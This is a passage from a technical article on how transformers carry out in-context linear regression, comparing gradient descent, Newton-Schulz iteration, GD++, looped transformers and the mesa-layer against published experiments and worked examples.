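| 2 | 4 | 3.05 | 3.48 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.70 | 3.93 | −10.76 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.97 | 4.00 | −213.80 |

The stability limit of 0.5 applies here as it does to gradient descent, but a starting scale above the limit makes the error grow faster here because each iteration squares it.

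The identity also explains the difference in speed. With η = 1/s_max, gradient descent takes about κ ln(1/ε) steps to reduce the error to a fraction ε of its initial value, where κ is the condition number of S and s_max is its largest eigenvalue. Newton-Schulz takes about the base-2 logarithm of that number, log₂ κ + log₂ ln(1/ε). At κ = 100, reducing the slowest error component to 1% takes 459 gradient descent steps or 9 Newton-Schulz iterations.

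### The starting scale

η now appears only once, in M₀. It affects whether the iteration converges and how fast, but not the limit. Halving it costs about one extra iteration, so a starting scale a thousand times too small costs about ten. This makes the scale hard to recover from a network's behaviour, because an observer who assumed half the scale and one more iteration would find almost the same predictions.

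Many accounts start from a multiple of S instead of a multiple of the identity. With M₀ = cS, the initial residual is I − cS², and k iterations equal 2ᵏ gradient steps in which S multiplies each gradient. S is an unhelpful preconditioner here because it squares the condition number. In the running example, c = 1/16 gives an initial residual of 0 in the first direction and 15/16, about 0.94, in the second. Seven iterations reduce the residual in the second direction to 0.0003. Gradient descent at η = 0.25 needs about 29 steps to get that far, and the iteration started from I/4 needs five.

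Starting from cS rather than ηI helps when there are fewer examples than dimensions. With only the first pair of the running example, S = diag(4, 0). If the iteration starts from ηI, the second diagonal entry of M doubles at every step, because the subtracted term is zero there. This does not affect w, since Xᵀy has no component in that direction, but after 20 iterations the entry has grown a millionfold, which is risky in finite precision. Starting from cS keeps the entry at zero.

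The scale c must be strictly smaller than 2 divided by the square of S's largest eigenvalue. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, by Fu, Chen and colleagues, which first compared this iteration with trained transformers layer by layer, sets c equal to this bound. In the running example, that gives c = 2/16 = 1/8, so the residual in the first direction starts at −1, becomes 1 when squared, and stays there. The first weight is zero from the first iteration on, and the prediction converges to 3 instead of 4. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, by Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), gives the correct open interval. The plots by Fu and colleagues show their Newton baseline converging, so the printed value is probably a slip in the formula.

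### Predictions from every layer

Fu and colleagues used the 12-layer transformer and the noiseless 20-dimensional task of Garg and colleagues, with 8 attention heads per layer and up to 40 examples per prompt. To see what the network could predict at each depth, they froze it and trained a new linear readout on each layer's hidden states. The 12 readouts' predictions become more accurate with depth.

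They then compared each layer with each step of a known algorithm. For one prompt, the network's errors at successive positions form a vector, and so do the algorithm's. They measured the cosine similarity between these vectors and averaged it over prompts. For each layer, they found the number of steps at which the algorithm was most similar. The table lists these numbers from their appendix, with a range where several step counts have the same similarity to three decimals. The appendix includes gradient descent only at 1, 50, 100 steps and so on, so its smaller entries in the table are rough.

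| Layer | Newton-Schulz iterations | Conjugate gradient steps | Gradient descent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | under 50 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | about 50 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | about 50 |
| 6 | 10 | 7 | about 50 |
| 7 | 14 | 12–18 | 200–250 |
| 8 | 16–19 | 24–34 | 400–1,000 |
| 9 | 20 | 37–40 | 900 or more |

From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer makes about as much progress as three Newton-Schulz iterations. After that, the predictions have nearly converged to least squares, and the trend stops. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer rises much faster, and some single layers make as much progress as hundreds of steps. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern in a 12-layer model with one head per layer, in a 24-layer model, and with noisy outputs, where they applied the iteration to S + λI.

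These two trends are not independent evidence, because k Newton-Schulz iterations achieve as much as 2ᵏ gradient descent steps. Any method that matches Newton-Schulz iteration for iteration must therefore be exponentially faster than gradient descent. Fu and colleagues' comparison of the two algorithms shows the same exponential trend without a transformer.

For comparison, a 10-layer LSTM, an older, recurrent kind of network that reads the prompt one token at a time and keeps a running memory, was trained in the same way. Its predictions did not improve with depth, and a readout from its first layer did as well as the full network. Its errors were most similar to those of online gradient descent, with a similarity of 0.954, against 0.920 for Newton-Schulz. The transformer's errors had a similarity of 0.806 to those of online gradient descent and 0.991 to those of Newton-Schulz. This kind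 of readout therefore does not produce gradual improvement over layers in every deep network trained on the task.

A harder test used inputs from distributions with condition number 100. Half of the covariance eigenvalues were 100 and the other half were 1, with directions chosen at random for each prompt. The final transformer layers still matched about 21 iterations, as they had on well-conditioned inputs, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps, so one plain gradient step per layer cannot explain the result. A fixed preconditioner stored in the weights cannot explain it either, because the directions differed between prompts.

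Fu and colleagues found a weaker match when they compared implied weights on these prompts. Cosine similarity with Newton-Schulz reached only 0.935, compared with 0.974 on well-conditioned inputs, and similarity with gradient descent reached 0.933 after 3,000 steps. Once both algorithms have nearly converged, the final similarity provides little evidence for one over the other, so the argument depends on how quickly the layers converge.

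### Other fast methods

Fu and colleagues also compared the transformer with BFGS, which builds up an estimate of the inverse curvature from successive gradients. The transformer converges at a similar rate to BFGS from about layer 6 to layer 11. It converges faster than L-BFGS, a variant that remembers only the most recent updates, and faster than conjugate gradient, which chooses each new direction to avoid undoing progress along earlier ones. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that transformers "(approximately) implement some second-order method", not that they run Newton-Schulz in particular.

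Even this weaker claim depends on how one interprets the step counts. Conjugate gradient and Newton-Schulz describe the predictions at layer 9 equally well, with similarities of 0.994 and 0.993. But 20 Newton-Schulz iterations starting from cS produce powers of S up to about two million, while 40 steps of conjugate gradient produce none above 39. The network can evidently make predictions this good without computing powers of S anywhere near two million.

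Fu and colleagues would also have found a different number of iterations per layer for the same network, rather than three, if they had used another starting matrix. In the running example, seven iterations from S/16 got as far as five from I/4. The gap widens with the condition number. At a condition number of 100, reaching an error of 1% takes 16 iterations with the first kind of start and 9 with the second.

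They argue from theory that no method limited to gradients can converge this fast, because known lower bounds imply that such methods need a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε) on the hardest problems. These bounds are less decisive in 20 dimensions, where conjugate gradient with exact arithmetic finishes in at most 20 steps. (Its higher counts in the table probably come from rounding error on prompts with about 20 examples, where S is close to singular.) The bounds also don't cover a network that alters its inputs between gradient steps, because it no longer works on a single fixed loss.

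None of these alternatives has a learning rate that an observer could read from the weights. Conjugate gradient does use a step length, but it calculates that length at each iteration by minimizing the loss along the chosen direction, so the examples determine it completely.

### Building the iteration into a transformer

Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can perform k iterations exactly. Three layers prepare M₀, each iteration takes one layer, and five more layers turn the result into a prediction. The network does not need to store M itself, which would take 400 numbers in 20 dimensions. Each token holds its input xⱼ together with the product Mxⱼ. Attention over the tokens can then form

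Σ (Mxⱼ)(Mxⱼ)ᵀxᵢ = MSMxᵢ,

and subtracting this from 2Mxᵢ gives the new product for token i. (As printed, the two attention heads that compute the sum have identical value matrices, which would yield the absolute value of each score. One of them needs a minus sign.) The hidden size therefore only has to grow in proportion to the dimension. The trained models agree with this, since a hidden size of 32 or 64 was enough to match least squares in 20 dimensions.

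In other respects the trained network does not fit the construction. With 12 layers, the construction can perform four iterations, while the trained network matches about 20 by its ninth layer. The construction also uses full attention in its iterating layers. A causal model would need a different M at every position, because each position can attend to a different set of examples. Fu and colleagues only sketch how the proof might extend to that case.

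A more basic difference between the construction and the trained network is what the query token holds in the middle layers. In the construction, it holds only Mx and x, for the query input x, until the last five layers, while the outputs yⱼ sit unchanged in their own tokens. A linear readout from the query token in a middle layer therefore could not predict better than chance. Readouts from the trained network's middle layers predict well, so its query token must already contain information about the outputs. Whatever the network computes, it seems to keep a running prediction and improve it from layer to layer.

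In Giannou and colleagues' construction for linear attention, one Newton-Schulz iteration takes two layers for a general matrix and one for a symmetric matrix such as S. Forming S and multiplying out the answer takes three more layers, so regression with T iterations takes T + 3 layers. Gradient descent needs more layers, but it uses less memory because it can update w without storing S or M.

They also compared trained networks with faster relatives of the iteration. The third-order version is

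M ← M(3I − 3SM + (SM)²),

which raises the residual to the third power instead of the second. Their networks had one to six linear attention layers, with ten-dimensional inputs and 50 examples per prompt. To compare functions and not just errors, they varied one coordinate of the query and plotted the output. Within the training range, the curves lay between those of the second-order and third-order iterations with as many steps as the network had layers.

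Giannou and colleagues explain this by comparing the highest powers that the layers and the iterations can reach. A linear attention layer multiplies three quantities that depend on its input, so if S is in the input, one layer can reach S³ and two can reach S⁹. Starting from cS, the second-order iteration reaches S³ after one step and S⁷ after two, while the third-order iteration reaches S⁵ and then S¹⁷. Two layers can therefore reach a slightly higher power than two second-order steps, but a lower one than two third-order steps. This makes the result plausible, but it only gives an upper limit on what the layers could compute. Performance also stopped improving after four layers, which they attribute to difficulties in training.

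For queries outside the training range, the outputs of Giannou and colleagues' networks were no longer linear in the query, although least squares and both iterations are linear there. The layer's design may be the cause. Its attention has no mask, so the query token can attend to itself, which introduces higher powers of the query. Von Oswald and colleagues excluded the query from the keys and values in their 2022 experiments, which keeps the prediction linear. The failure is evidence that Giannou and colleagues' networks do not run either iteration exactly, but it provides little evidence about networks with a different mask.

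### Logistic regression and a computed step size

Linear regression is unusual in that the curvature S is the same everywhere, so that a single inverse solves the problem. In logistic regression the outputs are labels, +1 or −1, and the curvature changes with w. Newton's method then has to compute a new inverse at every update:

w ← w − η(w) H⁻¹∇f(w),

where f is the logistic loss with a penalty on the size of w, and H is its curvature at the current w. The classic choice η = 1 can fail far from the minimum. The damped version that Giannou and colleagues use takes

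η(w) = 1/(1 + δ), with δ² = ∇f(w)ᵀH⁻¹∇f(w),

once the loss has been suitably rescaled. When δ = 1 the update covers half of the full Newton step, when δ = ¼ it covers 80%, and near the minimum it covers nearly all of it.

They construct a transformer that approximates each of these updates with 11 + 2k layers, where k is the number of iterations needed to compute the inverse. Linear attention does the matrix multiplications, and the feed-forward layers with ReLU activations approximate the remaining functions, including η(w). Depth grows very slowly with the required accuracy, but the width needed to keep each update's error below ε grows as 1/ε⁴.

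In this constructed network, an activation holds the step size. The network computes it from the gradient and the curvature, so it varies across prompts and updates. The weights therefore contain no single learning rate, and fitting a constant to the outputs would give an average that the network never uses.

Giannou and colleagues trained transformers on five-dimensional problems with 26 examples, using the solution found by Newton's method as the target. This experiment is less informative about the mechanism, because a network trained on that target will produce a similar output whatever algorithm it uses. The trained networks approximated the solution in far fewer layers than the construction needs, which suggests that they use a different method from Newton's.

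### Gradient steps on changing inputs

There is a rival explanation in which every layer still takes a gradient step. The variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues needed for their deeper networks is called GD++. In addition to a gradient step with rate η, each layer changes all the inputs, including the query:

x ← (I − γS)x,

where S is the data matrix of the current inputs and γ is a second constant. An eigenvalue s of S thereby becomes s(1 − γs)². A suitable γ shrinks the large eigenvalues more than the small ones, so the next gradient step faces a lower condition number.

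In the running example, setting η = 1/4 and γ = 1/12 in the first layer changes the eigenvalues from 4 and 1 to 1.78 and 0.84, which lowers the condition number from 4 to 2.1. The table below shows the next layers if each one multiplies both constants by 9/4 to compensate for the shrinking inputs. The last three columns give the fraction of the error left in the second weight. The first weight is exact after one layer in all three methods. Newton-Schulz starts from I/4, which counts as its first layer.

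| Layer | η in GD++ | Condition number before the step | GD++ | Newton-Schulz | Gradient descent at η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.12 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.32 | 0.097 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 2.85 | 1.05 | 0.0047 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 6.41 | 1.00 | 0.00001 | 0.010 | 0.24 |

With these constants, if the smaller eigenvalue is below the larger one by a small fraction e, the gap shrinks to about ¾e² after the next layer. Newton-Schulz squares the error in the same way, but it updates an estimate of the inverse instead of the inputs. When the condition number is high, the first phase is as long as in Newton-Schulz, because a very small eigenvalue grows relative to the largest by a factor of at most 9/4 per layer.

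In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) proved the general result that GD++, with suitable constants, reaches an error of ε in a number of layers that grows like log κ + log log(1/ε), the same rate as Newton-Schulz. They offer this as a plausible explanation of Fu and colleagues' findings. Fu and colleagues acknowledge the result in a footnote to a later version of their paper and take it as support for their own claim, since GD++ approximates the inverse implicitly.

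The two accounts agree on speed but differ on the learning rate. Newton-Schulz has one starting scale, whereas GD++ has a value of η in every layer. Each η is meaningful as a learning rate only relative to the curvature of the inputs that its layer receives. In the fourth layer of the example, η is 2.85, nearly six times the stability limit for the original inputs, but the method still converges because the inputs are smaller by then.

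The results for ill-conditioned data do not distinguish between the accounts either. GD++ computes its correction from each prompt's own S, so it can handle random directions. Rescaling the inputs also fails to distinguish them if the starting scale of Newton-Schulz is a fixed weight, like the constants in GD++. Doubling the inputs of the running example changes S to diag(16, 4). Newton-Schulz started from I/4 then has a residual of −3 in the first direction and diverges. GD++ with the constants above has the same residual after its first step. Only a network that computes its scale from the prompt would be unaffected.

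The readouts favour GD++ over Fu and colleagues' construction. In GD++, the query token carries a prediction that every layer corrects, as a readout from a middle layer requires. This advantage comes from how the network arranges its information, and a Newton-Schulz-type iteration could use the same arrangement. The case for GD++ is stronger for linear attention, because von Oswald and colleagues matched trained networks with two fitted constants per layer. Fu and colleagues' network has softmax attention and feed-forward layers, and nobody has identified these constants in its weights.

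Linear attention can do more than GD++. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that each layer of any linear transformer of this kind, on any data, keeps a linear model of the original inputs. When the weight matrices are diagonal, four constants determine what a layer does, and GD++ uses only two of them. The other two let a layer use information about the outputs to change the inputs, and scale the outputs up or down according to the sum of their squares. The resulting updates resemble gradient descent with momentum, in which each step also continues part of the previous one, but with matrices in place of the step size and the momentum constant.

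These additional constants matter when the noise level varies between prompts. Vladymyrov and colleagues found that GD++ then behaves roughly like ridge regression with one fixed noise level, so it regularizes too strongly for some prompts and too weakly for others. Linear transformers trained with all four constants did better, apparently by shrinking the outputs more when their size indicated more noise. One can still write each layer of these transformers as a kind of preconditioned gradient step, but no single one of its several trained constants sets the size of the update.

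### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, so its constants cannot grow from one layer to the next as they do in the table above. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024), by Gatmiry and colleagues, studies loops of a single linear attention layer. With suitable weights, L loops carry out L steps of gradient descent, multiplying every gradient by the same preconditioner A. The paper also shows, for a restricted form of the weights, that the loss is close to its minimum wherever its gradient is small, so training cannot stall at a poor solution.

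This leaves open how much the extra loops help. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that the loss bound in Gatmiry and colleagues' paper is no better than what a single gradient step achieves. For the same setting, it proves that the best looped transformer with two or more loops beats the one-layer version, and that a number of loops proportional to the logarithm of the dimension makes the loss very small. This result applies to random inputs with enough examples, for which one preconditioner suits nearly every prompt.

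On a given prompt, a looped linear transformer still converges at the rate of a first-order method. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) bounds its error after T loops by exp(−T/2κ) times the size of the query, where κ is the condition number. When κ is 100, the bound reaches 1% of the query's size after about 920 loops. Weight sharing doesn't cause the slow convergence, since Newton-Schulz also repeats the same operation at every iteration. An earlier construction by Giannou and colleagues runs Newton-Schulz in a looped transformer, using 13 layers per iteration.

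Looping makes the learning rate easier to define. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) studies a linear transformer that applies a single layer several times and then returns an estimate of w. Under its definition, the weights implement gradient descent only if the layer's update equals a gradient step with the same learning rate η > 0 on every dataset and at every repetition. In the paper's simplified model, the weights that meet this definition form a family with one free parameter, η. Training with more repetitions moves the solution towards this family and improves results outside the training distribution, even when the loss within it was already zero. With few repetitions, other weights can fit the training distribution equally well, and they may have no such η.

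### Testing the intermediate matrix

The evidence from trained softmax transformers is correlational. Fu and colleagues show that predictions read from successive layers improve at about the same pace as those of a second-order method. These predictions come from a retrained readout, which can recover information present in a layer whether or not later layers use it. The evidence is stronger for linear attention, because Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that each layer multiplies the inputs by some matrix, but their theorem does not show that this matrix is an approximate inverse in a trained model.

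A causal test would change the intermediate quantity M inside the network and check whether the later predictions change as they would under the algorithm. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Giannou and colleagues report such a test, and none seems to have been published. The test would first require locating M, which is difficult if the network only holds products such as Mxⱼ spread over many tokens.

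The algebra does make a sharp prediction for such a test. If an experimenter replaces the correct inverse by S⁻¹ + E, the next Newton-Schulz iteration returns

2M − MSM = S⁻¹ − ESE,

so an error of 10% in one direction becomes 1%. If a layer really performs three iterations, the error should be about one part in a hundred million a single layer later. Rounding need not spoil this. *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* (2026), which analyses the same iteration as a way to invert matrices inside other sequence layers, starts its proof of numerical stability from the fact that in exact arithmetic the residual never exceeds 1 and M never exceeds twice the size of the true inverse.

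Under GD++, by contrast, changing the transformed inputs in a middle layer would alter only the corrections that later layers make, not the running prediction at that layer. Applying the same invertible matrix to every transformed input, including the query, would change how quickly those corrections converge but not the least-squares answer they reach, as long as the step sizes remained stable.

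## The mesa-layer: exact least squares inside one attention layer

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from prompts laid out as regression problems. Language models instead learn to predict the next element of a sequence at every position, and nobody marks which elements are inputs and which are outputs. In their 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues tested whether this kind of training also produces networks that fit a linear model to a sequence as they read it. They call an optimisation process that arises inside a trained network mesa-optimisation. They also designed the mesa-layer, an attention layer that computes the best fit exactly and has a learning rate only in a limiting case.

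### Sequences with a hidden rule

The basic task is a linear dynamical system. Each sequence has its own random orthogonal matrix W*, which can rotate or reflect a vector but does not change its length. The first state s₁ consists of ten random Gaussian numbers, and each later state is W* times the previous one plus Gaussian noise. The standard way to predict the next state is to find the matrix Φ that minimises

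½ Σ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²

over the sequence so far, and to apply it to the newest state.

Von Oswald and colleagues also used two harder tasks. In the partially observed task, a hidden state of 15 numbers follows a linear rule, but the network receives only five numbers per step, so a single observation isn't enough to predict the next. They prove that, with Gaussian noise, the most likely next observation is a linear function of several past observations, so least squares still applies if each input contains, for example, the last five. In the nonlinear task, the regression is linear in features that a small network computes from the state, and the transformer has to learn suitable features as well as the rule.

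### Preconditioning first, then one gradient step

Proposition 1, described earlier, builds one gradient step into one linear attention layer. Stacking that layer in a causal network gives the biased procedure that Ding and colleagues analysed. Proposition 2 avoids the bias by dividing the work into two stages. The early layers leave the prediction alone and transform the current element sₜ into an approximation of Hₜsₜ, where

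Hₜ = (S + λI)⁻¹

and S is the data matrix of the inputs up to that position. The last layer then takes one gradient step from Φ = 0, with the transformed element as its query. It returns Σ sᵢ₊₁ (sᵢ · Hₜsₜ), which is the ridge prediction. (Von Oswald and colleagues write λ for the inverse of the penalty. Here λ is still the penalty itself.)

In the running example with λ = 1, S + λI is diag(5, 2), so the first stage turns the query (1, 1) into (0.2, 0.5). Its dot products with the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1) are 0.4 and 0.5. The last layer then returns 2(0.4) + 3(0.5) = 2.3, the ridge prediction found earlier.

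The early layers can approximate Hₜsₜ with a truncated Neumann series, which needs no explicit inverse. For a query q, it starts from z = 0 and repeats

z ← z + α(q − (S + λI)z).

The product Sz equals Σ xᵢ(xᵢ·z), which linear attention computes if the inputs serve as both keys and values. The series converges only if the constant α is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of S + λI.

This is gradient descent in another form. At α = 0.2, the first three repetitions in the example lead to predictions of 1.40, 1.76 and 1.98, and gradient descent on the ridge objective with η = 0.2 gives the same predictions. In general, m repetitions followed by the last layer give the same prediction as m gradient steps. The learning rate is therefore still present as α in the preconditioning layers, and the last step has a rate of 1. The construction improves accuracy under causal attention because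 the original inputs remain available as keys and values. Each position gets the result of m gradient steps on everything up to that position, and does not inherit poor estimates from earlier positions.

The Neumann series is no faster than gradient descent, so von Oswald and colleagues used Chebyshev iteration as a reference algorithm for their experiments. Chebyshev iteration varies its constants from one repetition to the next. With well-chosen constants, the number of repetitions it needs grows with the square root of the condition number instead of the condition number itself.

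### Building the layer

The mesa-layer replaces this approximation with the exact solution. Each of its attention heads works as follows:

1. Trained matrices turn every token into a key k, a value v and a query q, as in any attention layer.
2. The keys are the inputs of a regression problem and the values are its targets. At position t, the head looks for the matrix Φ that minimises ½ Σ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ½λ‖Φ‖², where the sum covers all positions up to t.
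3. The solution is Φₜ = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) Pₜ, with Pₜ = (Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹. The head obtains Pₜ from Pₜ₋₁ by recursive least squares, starting from P₀ = I/λ.
4. The head applies this matrix to the current query. Another trained matrix projects the result Φₜqₜ, and the layer adds it to the token.

The mesa-layer differs from linear attention only in the matrix Pₜ. It can multiply the query by Pₜ and then run linear attention with the transformed query, as in Proposition 2.

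Suitable weights for the linear task are simple. If each token holds the current and previous states, the key copies the previous state, and the value and query copy the current one. The layer then fits the rule that takes each state to the next and applies it to the newest state. Training found such weights easily. It also adjusts λ, which starts at 1 and has a separate value for each head. Training thus determines which regression problem the layer solves with its built-in method.

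Compared with standard attention, the recursion adds two matrix-vector products and two vector-vector products at each step. Its memory does not grow with sequence length. Training would normally require storing Pₜ for every position, but von Oswald and colleagues store only the last one and recover the others by running the Sherman-Morrison formula backwards. The recursion still has to process positions one after another, which slowed their experiments considerably. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) later redesigned the layer in *MesaNet*, both for this reason and because the original recursion becomes numerically unstable when the layer gradually forgets old pairs.

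### The learning rate as a limiting case

As shown earlier, ridge regression with a very large penalty λ is nearly one gradient step from zero with learning rate η = 1/λ. In the mesa-layer, S is now the data matrix of the keys, Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ, and a very large λ makes (S + λI)⁻¹ close to I/λ. The head then returns approximately (1/λ) Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q), which is linear attention scaled by 1/λ. In the original notation, λ is the inverse penalty, so λ itself is the learning rate in this limit.

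The next table compares the two outputs for the running example, in which least squares without a penalty predicts 4.

| Penalty λ | Mesa-layer | Linear attention times 1/λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.70 | 70 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.068 | 0.070 |

Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue s, the mesa-layer's output is λ/(λ + s) times the scaled linear-attention output. The two agree within 1% only if λ is at least 99 times as large as s. When the penalty λ is small, 1/λ does not act as a step size. In the λ = 0.1 row, 1/λ is 10, which is 20 times the stability limit for this data, yet the mesa-layer's prediction is the best it makes in any row.

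The same layer can also move away from the limit along the sequence, because λ stays fixed while S grows. In the linear task, each state entry has a variance of about 1. If the keys are copies of the states, the average eigenvalue of S grows by about 1 per position. A head with λ = 10 begins close to a gradient step with η = 0.1. After 50 positions, its output in a direction with the average eigenvalue is only a sixth of what that step would give.

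The meaning of λ also depends on the other weights. Doubling all keys and queries and multiplying λ by four leaves the output unchanged. Determining whether a head is close to one gradient step therefore requires comparing its λ with the keys it receives.

### One trained layer and its limits

A single linear attention layer trained on these sequences matches one gradient step. A single mesa-layer did far better, and reached the lowest possible error once it had enough examples. The error of the gradient step did not fall steadily as the sequence grew, because its step size η is fixed. The average eigenvalue of S is about t after t examples, so the step size is roughly right when t is near 1/η, too small before that and too large afterwards.

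The experiments leave open whether training always leads to the gradient solution. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) study this question for noiseless sequences whose transition matrix is diagonal and preserves lengths. They prove that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) trains a one-layer linear network to perform exactly one gradient step, provided that the weights start in a suitable diagonal pattern and the first state comes from a suitable distribution, such as one with independent Gaussian entries with mean zero. The product of two constants in the weights sets the learning rate. Training fixes this product, but the individual constants depend on the starting point. Without the condition on the first state, the trained network will generally not perform plain gradient descent on the least-squares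 loss.

Even when the network learns the gradient step, that step may not recover the transition matrix. Zheng and colleagues prove that it cannot if the first state has standard normal entries. In their sequences, each entry keeps its size from one state to the next. Over a long sequence, one gradient step therefore returns the correct prediction for each entry multiplied by η and by the square of that entry's size. No single η can correct this when the entries differ in size, but least squares does because it divides each one by its squared size. Zheng and colleagues divide by the number of examples, so the growth of S does not cause this failure.

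### Looking for the two stages in deeper networks

Von Oswald and colleagues next trained six-layer linear attention networks. Each token contained an empty slot for the prediction, two copies of the current state and one copy of the previous state. The layers can transform one copy of the current state and keep the other unchanged, as Proposition 2 requires.

Von Oswald and colleagues replaced the 3,200 weights of each head with 16 numbers read off the trained matrices. Averaging the compressed network with the trained one hardly changed the loss. This is weaker evidence for Proposition 2 than it may seem. The compression works because most blocks of the weight matrices are close to multiples of the identity, so the layers process all ten directions of the state alike. Many algorithms would have this property, because the training data look the same in every direction. Von Oswald and colleagues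 also concede that the compressed formula is hard to interpret as an optimisation algorithm.

Von Oswald and colleagues therefore fitted linear probes separately for each layer and position. One probe was trained to recover the next state and the other the preconditioned input Hₜsₜ. Both became more accurate with depth and sequence length. They concluded that the network combines the two constructions, with its layers improving the prediction and the preconditioning at the same time. As a further check, they gave a linear model the recovered Hₜsₜ instead of the raw states, and a single learning step worked much better.

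The inverse probe is more specific than the probes of Akyürek and colleagues, which tested for quantities that most of the candidate methods share. A stack of plain gradient steps never computes Hₜsₜ. GD++, the variant that also transforms the inputs, comes closer. As it equalises the eigenvalues of S, it multiplies the inputs by a matrix that approaches a multiple of S^(−1/2). In the running example, this turns the query (1, 1) towards the direction (1, 2), while the full inverse turns it towards (1, 4). A probe for the full inverse would probably also improve with depth in a GD++ network, so the result supports preconditioning in general more than Proposition 2 in particular.

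### Standard transformers

The constructions need each token to contain the previous state as well, which standard transformers have to copy in themselves. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a seven-layer softmax transformer does this in its first layer, as the two-layer network of 2022 did. They call this token binding. The first layer attends mainly to the current and previous positions, and a linear decoder can recover both states from its output with very little error. In the partially observed task, where the network needs a longer history, transformers with larger embeddings copied more past observations into each token.

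In the later layers of the softmax network, the inverse probe improved gradually, but the next-state probe improved sharply at the last layer. Proposition 2 predicts this pattern, with preconditioning first and a gradient step at the end. In Fu and colleagues' regression-trained transformer, by contrast, predictions improved steadily through the middle layers. Transformers may therefore organise the computation differently depending on how they are trained, even if both kinds use some form of preconditioning. Von Oswald and colleagues obtained similar probe results after adding feed-forward layers and layer normalisation.

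Von Oswald and colleagues also compared error curves. In the partially observed task, the error of a seven-layer transformer fell with sequence length much as the error of seven steps of the reference algorithm did (six preconditioning steps and one gradient step). In the nonlinear task, the two curves were almost identical. The reference algorithm received the true nonlinear features, so the match suggests that the transformer learned features of about the same quality. As in the 2022 experiments, the reference algorithm was tuned to perform well on the task, not to imitate the transformer. But matching error curves do not show that the predictions agree on individual sequences.

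These signs of optimisation do not appear in every trained network. In a control experiment, all sequences shared one fixed matrix W*, so there was nothing to infer from the context. A single linear attention layer then did far better than a gradient step, predicted accurately from very early in the sequence, and had less structured weights. In a six-layer network, the inverse probe performed poorly and barely improved with depth. The network had evidently stored W* in its weights.

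The evidence is less settled for sequences that shrink over time. The first version of the paper mentions that such sequences led to different algorithms. The revised version restricts the eigenvalues of W* to between 0.3 and 0.9 and reports that, as with orthogonal matrices, a single layer matches one gradient step and the inverse probe improves with depth.

### Regression prompts after sequence training

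If a transformer trained only on dynamics fits a linear model to its context, it should also solve ordinary regression problems. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their seven-layer softmax transformer sequences of the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, where yᵢ = W*xᵢ and the inputs xᵢ were unrelated to one another. Its error on the outputs rose at first, then fell as it received more pairs, although it had never trained on such prompts.

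The theory also predicts that a network that fits each element to the next will be at a disadvantage, because it will use the false pair (yᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) as an example alongside the true pair (xᵢ, yᵢ). When von Oswald and colleagues applied least squares to this mixture, the error fell in a similar way.

For long prompts, the false pairs double S, because the outputs also serve as inputs, but on average they add nothing to the sum of targets times inputs. The fitted matrix therefore approaches W*/2. Its predictions are half as large as they should be, and their squared error is a quarter of that from always predicting zero. So when von Oswald and colleagues describe the transformer's few-shot performance as not far from optimal, they are comparing it with the best linear fit to contaminated data.

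Von Oswald and colleagues reduced the error considerably by training a single marker token, with the transformer's weights fixed, and inserting it after each pair to separate the pairs. A trained prefix of 20 tokens reduced the error further, especially for the first few pairs. With these additions, the transformer could also learn a second task in the same prompt and largely replace the first. Least squares with equal weights would end up halfway between the two tasks after the same number of pairs from each. If the transformer does better than that, it must give less weight to older pairs, which neither the original mesa-layer without forgetting nor Proposition 2 does.

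### Replacing softmax layers with mesa-layers

The mesa-layer solves a least-squares problem by construction. The separate claim that standard softmax transformers learn to do the same is supported by probes, similar errors, and the results of replacing standard layers with a mesa-layer.

On the linear task, a two-layer hybrid with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer slightly outperformed two seven-layer networks, one with softmax attention throughout and the other with six linear attention layers after an initial softmax layer. One exact solver can therefore replace six standard layers on this task. This shows that least squares is sufficient for the task, but not that the six layers perform it, since they could predict equally well by another method.

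The same difficulty affects the language experiments. Von Oswald and colleagues trained small models on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code, with a context of 1,024 tokens. Every model had a softmax attention layer first, followed by softmax attention, linear attention or mesa-layers. They measured the prediction loss and an in-context learning score, which compares the loss at two positions in a sequence.

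The hybrids with mesa-layers did better than those with linear attention in every configuration. With two layers and no feed-forward layers, they essentially matched the pure softmax models, but with four layers plus feed-forward layers they did not. A gap also remained over longer contexts, possibly because the mesa-layer compresses the past into fixed-size matrices, whereas softmax attention keeps every token.

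These comparisons show that an exact solver is a useful component in a small language model, but they are much weaker evidence about what softmax layers do. Von Oswald and colleagues say the language results are "not sufficient to make claims" about mesa-optimisation in standard transformers, and describe it only as a possibility. They did not reverse-engineer the language models, and even on the synthetic tasks, a learned embedding layer made it difficult to read a clean algorithm from the weights. They also consider it unlikely that solving least-squares problems by gradient methods explains trained transformers in general.

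## Sequence layers that learn, compute or remove the step size

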